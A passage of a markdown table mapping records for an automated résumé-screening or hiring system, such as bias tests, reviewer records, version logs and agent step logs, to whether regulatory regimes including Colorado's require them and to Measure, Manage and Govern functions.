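| Bias tests | Optional as a safeguard; inferred for the hiring exception | Fairness evaluation required in Colorado | Optional | Measure |
| Repeated runs and samples of rejected applications | Optional | Inferred in Colorado, to show reliability | Optional | Measure |
| Records of the recruiter's reading | Inferred, if the employer claims human involvement | Details of human involvement required in Colorado | Inferred, to rebut the presumption | Manage |
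| Records of reviews after rejection | Optional | Optional | Required to the extent needed to show compliance | Manage |
| Decision to proceed, with approvers | Required | Approval required in Colorado | Optional | Govern, Manage |
| Version numbers and change log | Inferred, to know when to update | Inferred in Colorado | Inferred; the applicant can ask for the version number | Manage |
| Weekly check with fixed résumés | Optional | Optional | Optional | Measure |
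| Log of an agent's steps | Inferred, to explain the output | Inferred in Colorado | Inferred, to explain its role | Measure, Manage |
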